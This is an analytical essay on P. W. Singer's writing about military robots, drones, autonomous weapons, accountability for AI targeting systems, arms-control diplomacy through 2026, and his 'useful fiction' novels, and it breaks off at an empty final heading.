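# P. W. Singer on robots, autonomous weapons and AI in future warfare

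## Singer's career and the argument of "Wired for War"

Peter Warren Singer, not to be confused with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, is an American political scientist and strategist who writes about how new technology changes war. In his 2009 bestseller *Wired for War*, he argued that robots were entering combat faster than generals, lawyers or voters had noticed, and that they would change who fights as well as how. He has continued to make versions of that argument in testimony to Congress, in journalism and in two novels written with August Cole.

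Singer studied at Princeton and earned a doctorate in government at Harvard, where the political scientist Samuel Huntington taught him. According to *P. W. Singer*, a short Carnegie Council profile, he worked for the Pentagon's Balkans Task Force early in his career. He became known at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which appointed him the youngest senior fellow in its history. He is now a strategist at the think tank New America and a professor of practice at Arizona State University.

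His views are influential largely because of who reads them. He coordinated the defense policy task force of Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. His website, *P.W. Singer* (2026), lists positions on the National Security Agency's advisory board and a NATO board on unmanned craft at sea. *About P.W. Singer*, a shorter biography, adds the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense. He also says he has more titles on the US military's professional reading lists than any other author.

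Two earlier books had earned Singer a reputation for taking up subjects early: *Corporate Warriors*, on companies that hire out soldiers, and *Children at War*, on child soldiers. A Harvard professor told him he was making the child soldiers up. Even Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who disliked much of *Wired for War*, credited him in American Scientist (2009) with an extraordinary ability to spot changes in warfare before others do. A later primer, *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar* (2014), explained computer security to general readers.

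Singer has commercial interests in the subject too. He is founder and managing partner of Useful Fiction LLC, which writes researched stories about the future for clients that, according to DefenseScoop's *P.W. Singer*, range from NATO to Fortune 500 companies. He has also advised the drone maker Skydio. Both roles give him a stake in how seriously people take robotic war, but neither could have influenced the 2009 book, which came out before either firm existed.

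Three terms recur in Singer's writing on the subject. An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, and one that flies is called a drone. Someone may steer it remotely, or it may act partly on its own. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each use of force.

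### The book's method and its main claim

*Wired for War* has two parts. The first, "The Change We Are Creating", has nine chapters on the machines, the people who build them and the science fiction that inspired them. The second, "What Change Is Creating for Us", has thirteen chapters on the consequences for areas such as doctrine, terrorism, psychology, law and ethics.

Singer spent four years researching the book. He went through twenty years of each US service's professional journals and interviewed four-star generals, nineteen-year-old specialists, drone pilots who had never left the United States, human rights activists and a group of Iraqi insurgents. He confined himself to machines already in use or at the prototype stage because forecasts of war have a poor record. One of his examples is the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who announced in 1921 that the aeroplane had made every other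 part of the military obsolete. Singer defends his heavy use of anecdote by arguing that ethnographers work the same way and that enough stories together amount to data. This is a little generous, because stories gathered mostly from people who build, buy and operate robots are good evidence of what those people think but weaker evidence of how well the robots work.

Singer supports his argument with numbers. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 5,000 by the end of 2006, and Singer expected as many as 12,000 by the end of 2008. The drone inventory grew from a handful to 5,331, almost double the number of crewed aircraft. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), the interviewer asked Singer where he had found the nerve to write about robots during two low-tech wars. The premise was half right, since the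 roadside bomb, a low-tech weapon, created much of the demand for ground robots.

The totals count a hand-thrown, four-pound Raven and a Global Hawk costing about $35 million as one drone each. They also do not measure autonomy. Soldiers steered most of the ground robots by remote control, and the Army asked one manufacturer, iRobot, to remove artificial intelligence software from its machine.

Singer's largest claim is that robotics changes who fights wars, as well as the weapons used. At the book's launch, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Wired for War* (2009), he said that every earlier revolution in war had produced a weapon that shot faster, farther or with a bigger bang. With robotics, he argued, humankind was also losing its roughly 5,000-year-old monopoly on war. He thought this might prove a bigger change than the atomic bomb.

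That claim covers both machines replacing people in some jobs and different people doing the jobs that remain. The change in personnel was clear by 2009. One of the Army's best drone pilots was a nineteen-year-old high-school dropout, whom the Army asked back as an instructor. Replacement was much less advanced. Robots scouted and dealt with bombs, but a person still fired the weapons on a Predator drone or on SWORDS, a small armed ground robot.

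Singer's historical parallel is also more modest than his talk of revolution. He compared the robots of 2009 to the tanks, aeroplanes and submarines of the First World War, which did not change the fundamentals of war but proved too useful to give up. Being first with them brought no lasting lead, since Britain and France pioneered the tank and then lost the next round of fighting to a German army with better doctrine. General James Mattis, who shared the platform with Singer, said more firmly that the character of war changes but its nature does not.

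### What "in the loop" meant in practice

In *Robots at War* (2009), an extract from the book published in Wilson Quarterly, Singer argued that humans had begun moving out of the decision loop decades earlier, although officials were still saying they would always be in it. His main example is Aegis, a computer system that defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles. Its settings range from "semi-automatic", in which the crew works with the system to choose targets, to "casualty", in which the system operates as if the crew were dead. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, while Aegis was on its least autonomous setting. The system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter. The plane's course, speed and radio signal all indicated a civilian flight, but none of the 18 people in the command crew challenged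 the display.

Singer concludes that the human role had shrunk to a veto that people were unwilling to use. The case is indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because the crew authorised the shot. It is better evidence that a rule requiring human approval does not guarantee human judgement, which is a narrower point but matters just as much.

He then lists the pressures to reduce human control further. Robots save manpower only if one operator can supervise several, yet in research he cites, operators who handled two drones instead of one performed 50 percent worse on average. An enemy can jam the radio link, so commanders want a fallback for a robot that has lost contact. A robot that can automatically point a laser at a sniper could as easily fire a bullet, and the sniper may escape in the seconds a human needs to decide. Each pressure is a reasonable ground for one exception to human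 control, but Singer argues that the exceptions add up. He predicts that armed autonomous robots "are coming to war" because they make too much sense to the people who matter.

### Soldiers and their robots

The first chapter opens with a bomb-disposal team in Iraq losing its bravest member to a roadside bomb. That night the commander, a Navy chief petty officer, writes a letter of condolence. Singer then reveals that the casualty was a PackBot, a 42-pound tracked robot, and that the letter went to its maker, iRobot, which also sells vacuum cleaners. The chief took comfort that when a robot is destroyed, nobody has to write to its mother.

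Soldiers grieved for the robots they lost. Scooby-Doo, as its team called it, was one of the first robots lost in Iraq. According to Singer's captions on the book's website, the soldiers kept a tally of the dangerous missions it had gone on in their place. When it proved beyond repair, one of them did not want a new robot; he "wanted Scooby Doo back." Gusterson picks out a more troubling case from the book, in which a soldier ran through gunfire to rescue a PackBot, a robot that was there to take risks for him.

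These anecdotes do not establish how common such attachment was. Singer connects them to the more practical matter of trust. David Bruemmer, a scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory, told him that novices often got the most out of robots because they let the machine do its job. Bruemmer expected that soldiers would eventually decide how much autonomy to give a robot based on experience, with little regard to any principle about humans in the loop, but the crew of the *Vincennes* had also trusted their machine.

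### Motherships and swarms

The military had bought thousands of robots without settling how to fight with them. In *Wired for War?*, an article drawn from the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Singer (2009) described an Army unit in Iraq that received a Raven with no guidance on its use. The soldiers attached an Arabic label offering a reward for its return and lost it within days. Two rival doctrines were nonetheless taking shape.

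The US Navy was drifting, without quite intending to, towards the use of motherships, large craft that carry and direct smaller ones. In a 2006 wargame against an opponent much like China, Navy planners replaced all but 12 of an aircraft carrier's crewed planes with 84 unmanned ones, which reportedly tripled its striking power. Underwater, crewed submarines usually stay silent and listen because active sonar gives away their position, but a robotic scout can use it freely, and an enemy that fires on the scout reveals itself without killing anyone. Singer thought all this favoured the ideas of Julian Corbett, the British naval historian who wanted fleets dispersed, over those of the American admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, who wanted them massed for a decisive battle.

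A swarm consists of many simple machines that each follow a few rules and coordinate among themselves, without a central hub. Singer illustrates this with a program by the researcher Craig Reynolds in which artificial birds form a convincing flock by following three rules: do not crowd the others, match the speed and direction of those nearby, and head for the middle of the group. He also describes a study that applied the idea to weapons. In the study, cheap robots spread out in an almost random search, and any robot that finds a target broadcasts its position. Others converge on the target, each keeping track of how many are already attacking, and once there are enough, the rest go back to searching. A commander could influence the swarm by giving each type of target a points value.

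Singer contrasts motherships, which disperse firepower and centralise control, with swarms, which do the opposite. An enemy who cuts one of a mothership's links may stop the task that depended on it. A swarm has no single link to cut, but it may not act where or when its commander wants.

Singer cites a study of battles since Alexander the Great as evidence that swarming works. The side using swarm tactics won 61 percent of them. The swarmers in those battles were people, who could tell soldiers from civilians, so the figure applies only loosely to robots. One of his examples, the German U-boat packs of the Second World War, in fact took much of their direction by radio from headquarters ashore. Singer does not choose between the two approaches. He suggests that armies might combine them, with commanders stepping in where a swarm begins to cluster.

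The choice of doctrine also affects whether a human controls each shot. An operator aboard a mothership can approve every shot, while the commander of a swarm sets goals and then, as the strategist John Arquilla advises, does not intervene. The robots in the swarm are therefore fully autonomous weapons.

### Exponential trends, the singularity and robot revolt

Singer gives one chapter to exponential trends and another to robot revolt, and readers can easily think he predicted more than he did. But his forecast about computing power was his own, and it was exaggerated. He told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the power of a microchip doubles roughly every two years, so robots would be a billion times more powerful in about 25 years, and he insisted that he meant the number literally. Doubling every two years for 25 years gives a factor of about 5,800. A billionfold increase takes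 thirty doublings, or 60 years at that pace. To reach it in 25 years, power would have to double every ten months.

Some people extend such curves to predict the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. Singer did not go that far in the launch talk, though he wrote in the Wilson Quarterly extract that machines "may soon" overcome the advantage of the human brain. In the talk, he concluded that politicians and soldiers now had to discuss seriously subjects once left to science fiction conventions, and that conclusion holds despite the bad arithmetic.

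The dates in that extract are other people's predictions, which Singer warns could prove far off. In a 2004 survey by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, military officers on average expected humanoid robots in infantry combat by 2025, and robotics scientists by 2020. Robert Finkelstein, an engineer who helped run the survey, thought 2035 was more likely for a robot as capable as a human soldier. Singer also quotes the psychologist Robert Epstein, who doubts that anyone could limit a truly capable military robot, but Singer does not adopt this as his own prediction.

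Singer explained in the Brookings Institution's *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough to Guide Robot Warriors* that nobody can write a book about robots without discussing a robot revolt, so he had asked experts in science and the military what they thought of it. He did not expect such a world "any time soon". In 2009 he worried instead about people handing over decisions piece by piece, for reasons that seemed sensible each time.

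### The TED talk

Many more people have encountered the argument through his short TED talk in February, *Military robots and the future of war* (Singer, 2009), which has about 1.8 million views on TED's site. He kept the roadside bomb, the robot counts and the warning that war may become too easy to start, and added many photographs of real machines and prototypes, which made the case faster than his prose does.

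The talk leaves out motherships and swarms, and with them most of the book's practical advice to the military. It is also less specific about sources. The extract from the book attributes the warning about cheap wars to Lawrence Korb, a defense analyst whose record the reader can check. The version that DefenceTalk published attributes it to an unnamed former assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan.

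### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. According to *Author*, the biography on the book's website, the *Financial Times* chose it as a non-fiction book of the year and the US Army, Navy and Air Force made it official reading. The reviewer in the Cato Institute's review, also titled *Wired for War*, found Singer methodical and dispassionate. Mattis called the book superb but admitted he had only skimmed it. Major Franklin D. Rosenblatt, in another review titled *Wired for War*, suggested that a librarian would struggle to decide where to shelve it.

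Gusterson wrote the most searching of the critical reviews. He complained that Singer acts as a barker for the robotics industry for the first 180 pages, and that the sharp analysis of his earlier books appears only in the second half. The first chapter partly supports this complaint. Singer reports that SWORDS hit the bull's-eye seventy times out of seventy, but doesn't say who ran the test. Yet despite his enthusiasm, he also describes an automatic gun in Baghdad that apparently locked on to an American helicopter, and he contrasts iRobot's shotgun attachment with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being.

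Gusterson's charge of credulity is harder to answer. Singer quotes a drone pilot who can watch the back of a building for a "bad guy escaping" when troops enter at the front. Gusterson asks how someone thousands of miles away knows that the person running is not simply terrified of soldiers. Singer does not address this in the passage. He did tell the Brookings Institution audience about three strikes aimed at Osama bin Laden that hit civilians by mistake. He thereby concedes that crews misidentify targets, but the example doesn't explain how they are supposed to identify them correctly.

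Gusterson also thought that Singer had talked to too few outsiders, and noted that the chapter on roboticists who refuse military money is the shortest in the book. Singer did interview human rights workers, Red Cross officials and a Lebanese news editor, but they were better able to question how armies use robots than whether the robots did what their makers claimed. The book is weakest on the robots' actual capabilities. Gusterson found the jokes and film references tiresome, but Singer used them deliberately. He argues in his opening note that people absorb unfamiliar things through stories and a culture they already know.

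A different objection concerned the politics behind the wars. The reviewer in The American Conservative's *Killer Robots* wrote that too many of the people in the book want technical solutions to political problems, and that avoiding the Iraq war would have saved more American lives than any PackBot. The same reviewer, in ThinkProgress' *Review of Wired for War*, added that human invaders are as unwelcome as robotic ones. This criticism applies to Singer as well as his interviewees. He had used the Lebanese editor's remark that only cowards send machines to fight as evidence of the message robots send, but one remark, made with a drone overhead, cannot show whether people hated the machine or the bombing. Singer was closer to the reviewer on wars of choice than the review suggests, since he feared that democracies would be tempted into more wars if robots seemed to reduce the number of lives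 lost.

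## Remote war, accountability and whether autonomous weapons can be banned

In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012), a New York Times essay, Singer argued that remote warfare was already changing how the United States went to war. He wrote that drones had let presidents wage one air campaign without a vote in Congress and continue another past a legal deadline.

### The political price of remote war

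Singer's argument starts with the link between a democracy's citizens and its wars. Citizens help decide on war through their representatives and then share its burdens. The US Constitution accordingly makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war.

Singer admits that much of the public's connection to its wars had gone before drones arrived. The United States had no draft, and fewer than 0.5 percent of adults were on active duty. Congress had last declared war in 1942. Americans bought $185 billion of war bonds during the Second World War and none in the decade before the essay. Singer thinks the prospect of sending condolence letters still restrained politicians, because military deaths influence voters. A drone carries no crew, so he calls it a technology that "removes the last political barriers to war."

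Singer uses Pakistan as his example of a covert war. The United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes there since 2004, and Congress had never voted for or against them. The CIA ran the campaign, so civilian appointees and lawyers oversaw it. In earlier testimony to a House subcommittee, *Unmanned Systems and Robotic Warfare* (2010), Singer had counted 118 strikes and asked whether the United States was fighting three wars without noticing the third.

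Libya matters more to the argument because the United States fought there openly. Under the War Powers Resolution, a law passed after Vietnam, a president must tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. NATO's 2011 campaign against Muammar Gaddafi lasted longer than 60 days. The White House argued that the American part no longer counted as "hostilities", a word the law does not define, partly because it involved no ground troops, no US casualties and no serious threat of any. American drones carried out at least 146 strikes between 23 April and October, including the last one, on Gaddafi's convoy. In June, Gaddafi's forces shot down a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter, but hardly anyone noticed because it was unmanned.

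Singer concluded that presidents now needed approval only for operations that put Americans in danger. He supported most of the strikes but objected to how the government had authorised them, or failed to authorise them.

The Libyan case is a little weaker than Singer makes it. The White House also argued that the mission was limited and unlikely to escalate, and that US forces were not exchanging sustained fire with anyone. Crewed American aircraft kept attacking air defenses after NATO took over. Singer was also inconsistent about the timing of the strikes. In *Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012), he told Bernard, Nikolova and Silverman that all 146 came after the 60-day mark, but according to the dates in his own essay, the drones had started about four weeks before it.

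In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days with crewed aircraft, and President Clinton passed the 60-day limit without specific authorisation from Congress. No NATO airman died in combat. This suggests that low risk to a military's own forces loosens the restraint, however the military achieves it, and that removing the crew is only the most complete way to do so.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, pressed the point in Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?* (2012). She quoted a blogger who compared drone strikes to the "Tomahawk diplomacy" of the 1990s, when presidents fired cruise missiles at distant enemies, and the journalist Joshua Foust, who thought critics should blame Congress for giving its authority away. She then broke Singer's essay into five causal claims:

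- Weapons fired from a safe distance make armed conflict likelier.
- They blur civilian and military roles.
- They tempt leaders to avoid democratic debate.
- Debate makes conflict less likely.
- Fear of casualties restrains leaders.

She found all five plausible but untested. To establish the claim about armed conflict, for example, someone would have to show that countries with such weapons get into more disputes than otherwise similar countries without them. Carpenter also noted that Singer's own work on private military firms had found civilian and military roles blurring even without drones.

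Survey experiments have since tested the argument's claims about public opinion. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that drones affect Americans' support for military action, but in more qualified ways than critics had assumed. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016) found that support for drone strikes fell when people read that the strikes broke international law, while arguments about whether the strikes worked made much less difference. So people do not stop caring about a war merely because no American is at risk. But these experiments do not address Singer's complaint that nobody had asked Congress to decide on the use of force.

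Singer later narrowed the charge. He told Bernard, Nikolova and Silverman that critics confuse the tactic with the technology, since someone who objected to the drone strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen, would also have objected to a strike by an F-16. He was fairly comfortable with the military's use of drones in declared war zones, where a sniper becomes a target by shooting and a chain of command answers for mistakes. He worried about the covert strikes, in which officials chose targets based on who they seemed to be. On this account, drones mattered politically because they let a campaign of several hundred strikes run for years with no risk of a captured pilot appearing on television. That argument is the part of the 2012 essay that holds up best.

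### Crews who go home at night

Singer thought remote war could harm the people who fight it. In his TED talk he quoted a Predator crew member who described spending twelve hours at war, driving home and soon discussing the children's homework at the dinner table. He also said that drone pilots had higher rates of post-traumatic stress than many units in Iraq. A year later he told Congress that crews were "experiencing an entirely new type of combat stress."

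The daily commute between war and family was new, but two studies count against the claim about rates. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, well below the 10 to 18 percent then usual in studies of troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments. Both studies may undercount, because pilots can be grounded by a diagnosis and so have a reason to hide symptoms. But pilots of crewed aircraft have the same reason, so undercounting would not explain why the two groups had similar rates.

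### Who answers for what a machine does

In the same testimony Singer said that robots move the human role in decisions "geographically and chronologically" rather than removing it. A drone pilot decides from thousands of miles away. With an autonomous weapon, a programmer may have made the most important choice years before the battle.

Singer has little faith that software could take on the moral responsibility instead. Some roboticists have proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would stop a weapon from breaking the laws of war. In 2012 Singer called this "vapourware" because nobody had built one, and he doubted that it would help much if they did. He described a sniper in Somalia who fired with two women sitting in front of him and four children lying on top of him. Lawyers could argue for hours about whether a soldier may legally shoot back, so a program would have no settled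 rule to apply.

In an interview with the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, extracted in New America's *Peter Singer* (2024), Singer said that AI raises two kinds of moral question that no earlier technology raised. One is machine permissibility, or what a machine should be allowed to do by itself. The other is accountability, or who is responsible for what the machine does. His answer, according to the headline, is that humans must be held responsible.

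He applied this to real systems a month later in an essay for Defense One, *The AI revolution is already here*. Ukraine's Saker Scout is an autonomous weapon, a small drone that can find and attack 64 types of Russian military object without human oversight in places where jamming cuts the link to a pilot. The two Israeli systems he discusses are decision aids, software that proposes targets or options to a human commander, who formally decides. The Gospel marks buildings in Gaza for attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas, using data such as phone use and WhatsApp group membership.

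Singer took his account of the Israeli systems from Israeli soldiers who had spoken to +972 Magazine. According to them, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and commanders tolerated an error rate of about 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The acceptable number of expected civilian deaths in a strike ranged from 15 to 100. Using the Gospel, Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in two months, about five times as many as in a similar conflict a decade earlier. The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts check each target independently.

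Singer opens the essay by saying that AI systems are "determining which individual humans are to be killed", and later insists that a human is behind every key decision. These claims are consistent only if the key decisions are about policy. The software picked the names, but people chose the acceptable error rate and number of bystander deaths. Those choices are a useful place to look for responsibility. But on this reading, the officer who approves a particular strike may contribute very little. +972's sources said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target.

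Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons would leave a gap in accountability that no such principle can fill. It made the case in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A court cannot punish a machine. It can convict a commander who meant to kill civilians, or one who knew or should have known that subordinates would commit a crime and did nothing. But a weapon has no intentions and so commits no crime, and its commander may have been unable to foresee what it would do. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult, because US law gives military contractors broad protection and a victim abroad would struggle to prove that the product was defective. The roboticist Ryan Gariepy said in an interview with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, that civilians could die and everyone would say "it is just code".

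Singer's principle works reasonably well for Lavender, because officers set the thresholds knowingly and a court or parliament could ask them why. It works much less well for the Saker Scout. If the drone mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military one, the soldier who launched it and the engineer who trained it may both have followed every rule. Singer says that such people must understand that they are "ultimately responsible, both politically and legally", but he does not say what offence they would have committed. He also says that neither an AI system nor its operator can fully explain the system's choices, which makes it even harder to prove that anyone should have foreseen the mistake. His principle therefore answers Human Rights Watch only in part, because it identifies who should be held responsible but lawmakers would still have to create a way to do so.

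Human control has not guaranteed accountability either. The US Navy disciplined nobody aboard the *Vincennes* for shooting down the airliner. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues in AI's favour that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, while a machine can at least keep a detailed record of the information it used. It distinguishes such a record from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what happened.

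In one of Singer's anecdotes, a soldier in Iraq looked up and down an alley, saw nobody and kicked a detainee in the head, forgetting about the drone overhead. The whole command centre saw it on the drone's video, and the commander punished him. The video led to punishment because kicking a prisoner was already an offence and the commander was prepared to act. A US Senate bill would provide some of the accountability that is missing for autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and operators would have to be able to intervene or stop them.

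### Limits without a ban

Singer prefers rules of that kind to a ban. In April 2016, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing a ban, he wrote in *Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots*, an essay for Vice, that "that ship may already have sailed".

Later that year he and Heather Roff set out an alternative in Wired. Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, had recently compiled a database of weapons with some autonomous capability, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They began by arguing that the line had blurred between autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. The Pentagon makes this distinction in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

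A missile fired at a particular ship may carry the same sensor and much the same software as one sent to look for ships of that type. The difference is what the crew knew at launch. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that could act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires operators to use them that way. Policy can change much faster than a weapon, and so can the way operators use the weapon when they are losing a battle.

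Singer and Roff therefore looked at what a weapon does as well as its label. They asked whether it learns only before deployment or continues to learn afterwards, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer quite the one the testers approved. They also wanted both "positive" and "negative" controls. The terms are familiar from nuclear weapons, where positive controls ensure that a weapon works when a legitimate order arrives and negative controls ensure that it does nothing otherwise. Finally, they proposed putting some targets off limits to autonomous weapons.

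Their model was a rule about sea mines. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade navies to lay drifting contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A contact mine is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be, since it attacks whatever touches it. The diplomats specified what the mine had to do once nobody controlled it, which an engineer could build into the device, rather than requiring a sailor to approve each explosion. Mines still sank a great deal of merchant shipping in the First World War, so the rule did not make them humane, but it does show that law can regulate a weapon with no human in the loop. The Pentagon directive exempts mines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

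Singer often uses submarines to show why he expects bans to fail. The United States entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and it then supported treaties against the practice. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japan. The story is a good warning about peacetime promises, but it also counts against his own position. The treaties limited how navies could use submarines without banning them, and he and Roff proposed the same kind of limit for autonomous weapons. That limit collapsed as soon as keeping it became a disadvantage. The mine rule was different because it required a change in the device itself, which a wartime order can't undo.

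In the 2024 essay, Singer treated the argument as finished, saying that campaigners had failed to ban killer robots because "the tech is just too darn useful."

Supporters of a ban can reply that soldiers also found landmines and cluster munitions useful, yet most countries renounced both. They did so under treaties negotiated outside the UN's consensus forum, where a few powers had blocked progress. Amnesty International UK made this comparison in 2021, when Russia and the United States prevented an agreement on autonomous weapons. A treaty without the major powers can still make a weapon disreputable and harder to sell. Supporters can also argue for a narrower ban. In a joint statement in August 2026, reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross drew their "moral red line" at machines that target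 humans autonomously. A rule against such machines would still let a navy shoot down missiles automatically, and it seems close to the limits on targets that Singer and Roff had in mind.

The landmine precedent has since become less encouraging. Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that several countries had left that treaty, including Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia. They had kept the ban while they felt safe, roughly as Singer would predict.

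### The directive and the Geneva talks since 2016

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons and asks that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it has never banned these weapons or required a human in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the revision issued in January of that year, kept that phrase, and a defense official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change." The phrase is deliberately loose. A 2018 government paper explained that "appropriate" has no single meaning for every weapon, so the directive can allow a great deal of autonomy.

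On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine veteran, warned the defense secretary that weapons rushed into service could kill American or allied troops, and that an enemy might manipulate the weapons into doing so.

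Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's defense bill would require human judgment in planning attacks and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the text did not specify what that judgment should involve. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use these weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command that would combine the Pentagon's drone efforts.

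Diplomacy moved further in 2026 than Singer's 2024 verdict would suggest. On 5 September, a UN group of experts finished three years of work with a text that 128 countries accepted (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). Human Rights Watch (2026) considered the text "significantly watered down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes two rival timetables that would have produced a draft protocol in 2027 or 2028. Halfway through the November conference in Geneva, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

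The conference works by consensus, so that majority could not outvote the rest. On 21 November governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but they left open whether the text would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

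Singer has so far been right that the major military powers would not accept a general ban. He was too quick to dismiss the diplomats, who now have two years to work on the kind of limits he and Roff recommended in 2016. If the United States or Russia blocks the result, the other states can take the text to another forum and sign it among themselves, as they did with landmines, but the treaty would then lack two of the countries whose weapons it was meant to restrain.

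## Novels as forecasts: "Ghost Fleet", "Burn-In" and how the predictions have fared

Since 2015 Singer has put many of his forecasts into fiction written with August Cole, a former defense reporter for the Wall Street Journal. They call the method useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". *Ghost Fleet* (2015) depicts a war between the United States and an alliance of China and Russia. *Burn-In* (2020) is set in Washington after robots and AI have taken over much of its work. Both men say *Ghost Fleet* influenced policy more than anything else they had done, including their widely read non-fiction.

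### Why officials might read a novel

In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer argue that people are more likely to finish a gripping story than a white paper, and more likely to recommend it to a colleague. Stories also help readers who know nothing about a technology by showing a character using it. Stories can frighten readers too, and Cole and Singer think emotion leads people to act when understanding alone often doesn't.

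Their best example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US body that feared nobody would read its 182-page report on cybersecurity. It opened the report with a story by Singer and Cole about a congressional staffer who has to draft a law after cyberattacks on Washington. The commission was writing for Congress, so its readers saw how an attack could affect their own work before they reached the recommendations.

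The method requires every technology in a story to exist already or be in development, which rules out "vaporware". The story should stay within a generation or two of the present, and its plans should go wrong as they do in real wars. Writers must also cite their sources, and *Ghost Fleet* has nearly 400 endnotes. Cole and Singer say an admiral yawned in a Pentagon meeting and explained that the novel had kept him up. One of its disasters involved his programme, and an endnote showed that they had not made it up. They say the conversation eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness, but they name neither the admiral nor the programme.

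The idea of using fiction to forecast war is older than the acronym for it. The naval writer Hector Bywater published a factual book on Pacific sea power in 1921 and turned its argument into a novel, *The Great Pacific War*, four years later. Ziarnick's review, *Ghost Fleet*, found that Bywater's novel was still outselling the factual book two to one on Amazon. Canada's armed forces commissioned a novella, *Crisis in Zefra*, to accompany a 2005 report on future conflict. Its author, Karl Schroeder, told Liptak in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* that the scenarios had existed only as huge reports, which were not much use in that form.

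### Writing a story to order

Cole described the process on the podcast Building the Base. He and Singer start with non-fiction research, such as military doctrine and the trade press, and work out how far each technology is likely to develop. They choose the characters only after that, and let them change during the story.

*Setting the Stage* (Singer and Cole, 2026) is a series of scenes commissioned for players to read in an Air Force wargame about doctrine. In the first, set in 2030, a speechwriter named Josh Haup asks a military chatbot to outline a speech for the head of the Air Force. He wants to end by promising air superiority near China, but the chatbot recommends a different ending because the evidence it has just given him contradicts the promise. The second scene is set in 2035, 72 hours before war, after a Chinese simulation has wrongly predicted an American attack. Haup learns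 that China can probably destroy 94 percent of US bases and equipment in the region within a day. A third scene covers the cyberattacks on the day war breaks out.

The format is clever because it lets a tired officer ask the questions a player would ask. But the introduction also tells players its message outright, that the Air Force can no longer count on its existing tactics to beat China. The chatbot gives no source for the 94 percent, and for bacteria that could eat through a concrete runway, it cites an invented Chinese research paper from 2029. Wargames need assumptions, and nobody should mistake these for findings, but people can easily remember a precise figure after forgetting where it came from.

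### Evidence that stories change decisions

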